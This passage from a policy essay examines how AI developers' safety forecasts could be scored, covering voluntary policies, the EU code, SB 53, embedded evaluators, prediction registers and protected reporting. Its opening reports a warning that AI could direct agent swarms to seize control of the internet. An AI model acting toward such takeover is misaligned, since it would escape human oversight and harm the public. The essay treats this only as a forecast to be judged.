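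A third warning remains open until September 2027. Boston 25 News reports that in September 2026 Amodei warned that AI could become able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize control of the whole internet, perhaps within six to 12 months. Judges would have to decide what counts as seizing control of the internet, and how to establish that a system could do it if none tries.

If a warning doesn't include a probability, judges can't tell how much credit it deserves. "Substantial probability" might mean 20% or 80%, and those two forecasts would get very different scores. A company that uses the phrase can claim foresight if the event happens, and otherwise say that it never promised anything. "Could" is even safer for the company, because it is compatible with almost any outcome.

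The companies also decided whether their models had crossed the thresholds. A company that has announced an approaching threshold has usually prepared the safeguards already, so treating the next model as if it had crossed is less of a burden. A fair record would also have to include crossings that the company didn't warn about, and months in which it correctly expected no crossing.

### What current rules require

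Some developers have put forecasting into their policies. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, required staff to make informal forecasts of whether further training and elicitation would improve a model's test results before the next full round of testing. It didn't require them to give probabilities, or anyone to check the forecasts afterwards.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions. These estimates could be scored if companies state them precisely enough, but the code doesn't require anyone to score them. Signing is voluntary, and companies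 can publish summaries of their safety frameworks instead of the full text, so the public may never see the estimates.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish details of how they try to prevent risks to public safety. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can. The law also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest forecast that turned out wrong shouldn't violate it. SB 53 doesn't require developers to make or score such forecasts.

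Illinois has adopted an audit law, but an audit exposes failed predictions only if the auditor has to compare past predictions with results. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety plan won't object to missing scores if the plan doesn't require the company to score its predictions.

In September 2026, several companies pledged to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. The reports would cover the evidence, the main uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer hasn't yet acted on. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose the terms of their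 access.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes closest to proposing scoring. It calls for evaluators to try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and publish what they find. If the developer has to state a claim before the evaluators test it, the claim works as a prediction, though without a probability.

The pledges are voluntary, and neither they nor the EU code and SB 53 require developers to score their predictions.

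### Compulsory registers

The most direct remedy is to make disclosure mandatory, as US law does for many clinical trials. Sponsors must register these trials and post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of completing the trial. Because the trials are registered, anyone can see which results are missing.

Some sponsors failed to report clinical trial results even though the public could see that the results were missing. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of the trials and on time or late for 64%, leaving 1,523 trials without results. The government could have fined sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not fined any.

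A register of AI predictions might do better, because there are so few leading developers that journalists could easily notice if one left its entry blank. The main objection is that a developer could comply by registering trivial predictions. A regulator could prevent this by writing some of the questions itself, but it would need staff who understand the models. Some entries would also have to stay confidential, since a precise prediction about how a model could help an attacker might itself help one.

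### Sealed deposits with evaluators

A developer could instead give all its predictions to an embedded evaluator before testing. The evaluator would publish only the number submitted, the number resolved and the overall scores, keeping dangerous or commercially sensitive details private. This would prevent a developer from quietly dropping ten of its 20 predictions. It requires no new law, and the figures would fit well in the quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

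The objection is that evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's products to companies, for the first embedded partnership. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would rule out evaluators that do other significant commercial business with the developer.

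Evaluators also have little bargaining power. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days and received four. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that at least 20 are often necessary. Collecting sealed predictions takes much less time than testing a model, but an evaluator that fears losing access may hesitate to publish a bad score. A rule that fixes in advance which figures the evaluator must publish would reduce this pressure.

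### Pooled anonymous scores

Several developers could send their scores to a trusted organization that publishes only the combined result. No single developer would be embarrassed, and the public would learn how well the industry predicts its models' behavior and which kinds of harm it tends to miss. The EU code already lets companies consider joint forecasts and surveys when estimating their timelines.

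Anonymity is hard to maintain in a small group. If five developers have an average Brier score of 0.20 and the average rises to 0.25 after a sixth joins, anyone can work out that the newcomer scored 0.50, assuming the other scores stayed the same. The organization could publish ranges or combine several years of results, but those figures would be less informative.

Pooling also hides each company's score, which a regulator most needs when deciding whether to trust that company's safety claims. It gives the worst predictor no particular reason to improve. Pooled scores would be more useful for finding weaknesses in threat models that many developers share.

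### Protected reporting

US aviation rules give pilots and other staff a reason to admit mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and removed the names before sharing them. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

A similar system for AI could let a developer report a failed prediction without a regulator using the report as grounds for a penalty. But aviation's system receives reports from very many people, who are hard to identify once their names are removed. A report about a leading AI model would often reveal which company wrote it. Protection from a regulator also wouldn't stop private lawsuits, so a legislature might have to bar plaintiffs from using the report in court. That would deprive people harmed by a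 model of what may be their best evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

The closest existing proposals for AI would protect outside testers rather than developers. Speakers at a 2024 workshop, described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), called for giving these testers legal protection. This would help an independent red-teamer publish a developer's miss, but it wouldn't make the developer more willing to publish one itself.

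For investor lawsuits, a narrower change would not require new legislation, because the U.S. Code lets the SEC extend the protection for forward-looking statements by rule. The SEC could add forecasts of model behavior to the definition of a forward-looking statement and cover those that companies make around an IPO. To discourage selective publication, it could limit the protection to companies that file every forecast with an outside evaluator and publish all the scores. Investors might object that the change would protect careless forecasts as well as honest ones, because the current rule lets a company escape liability for a badly reasoned prediction that comes with adequate warnings.
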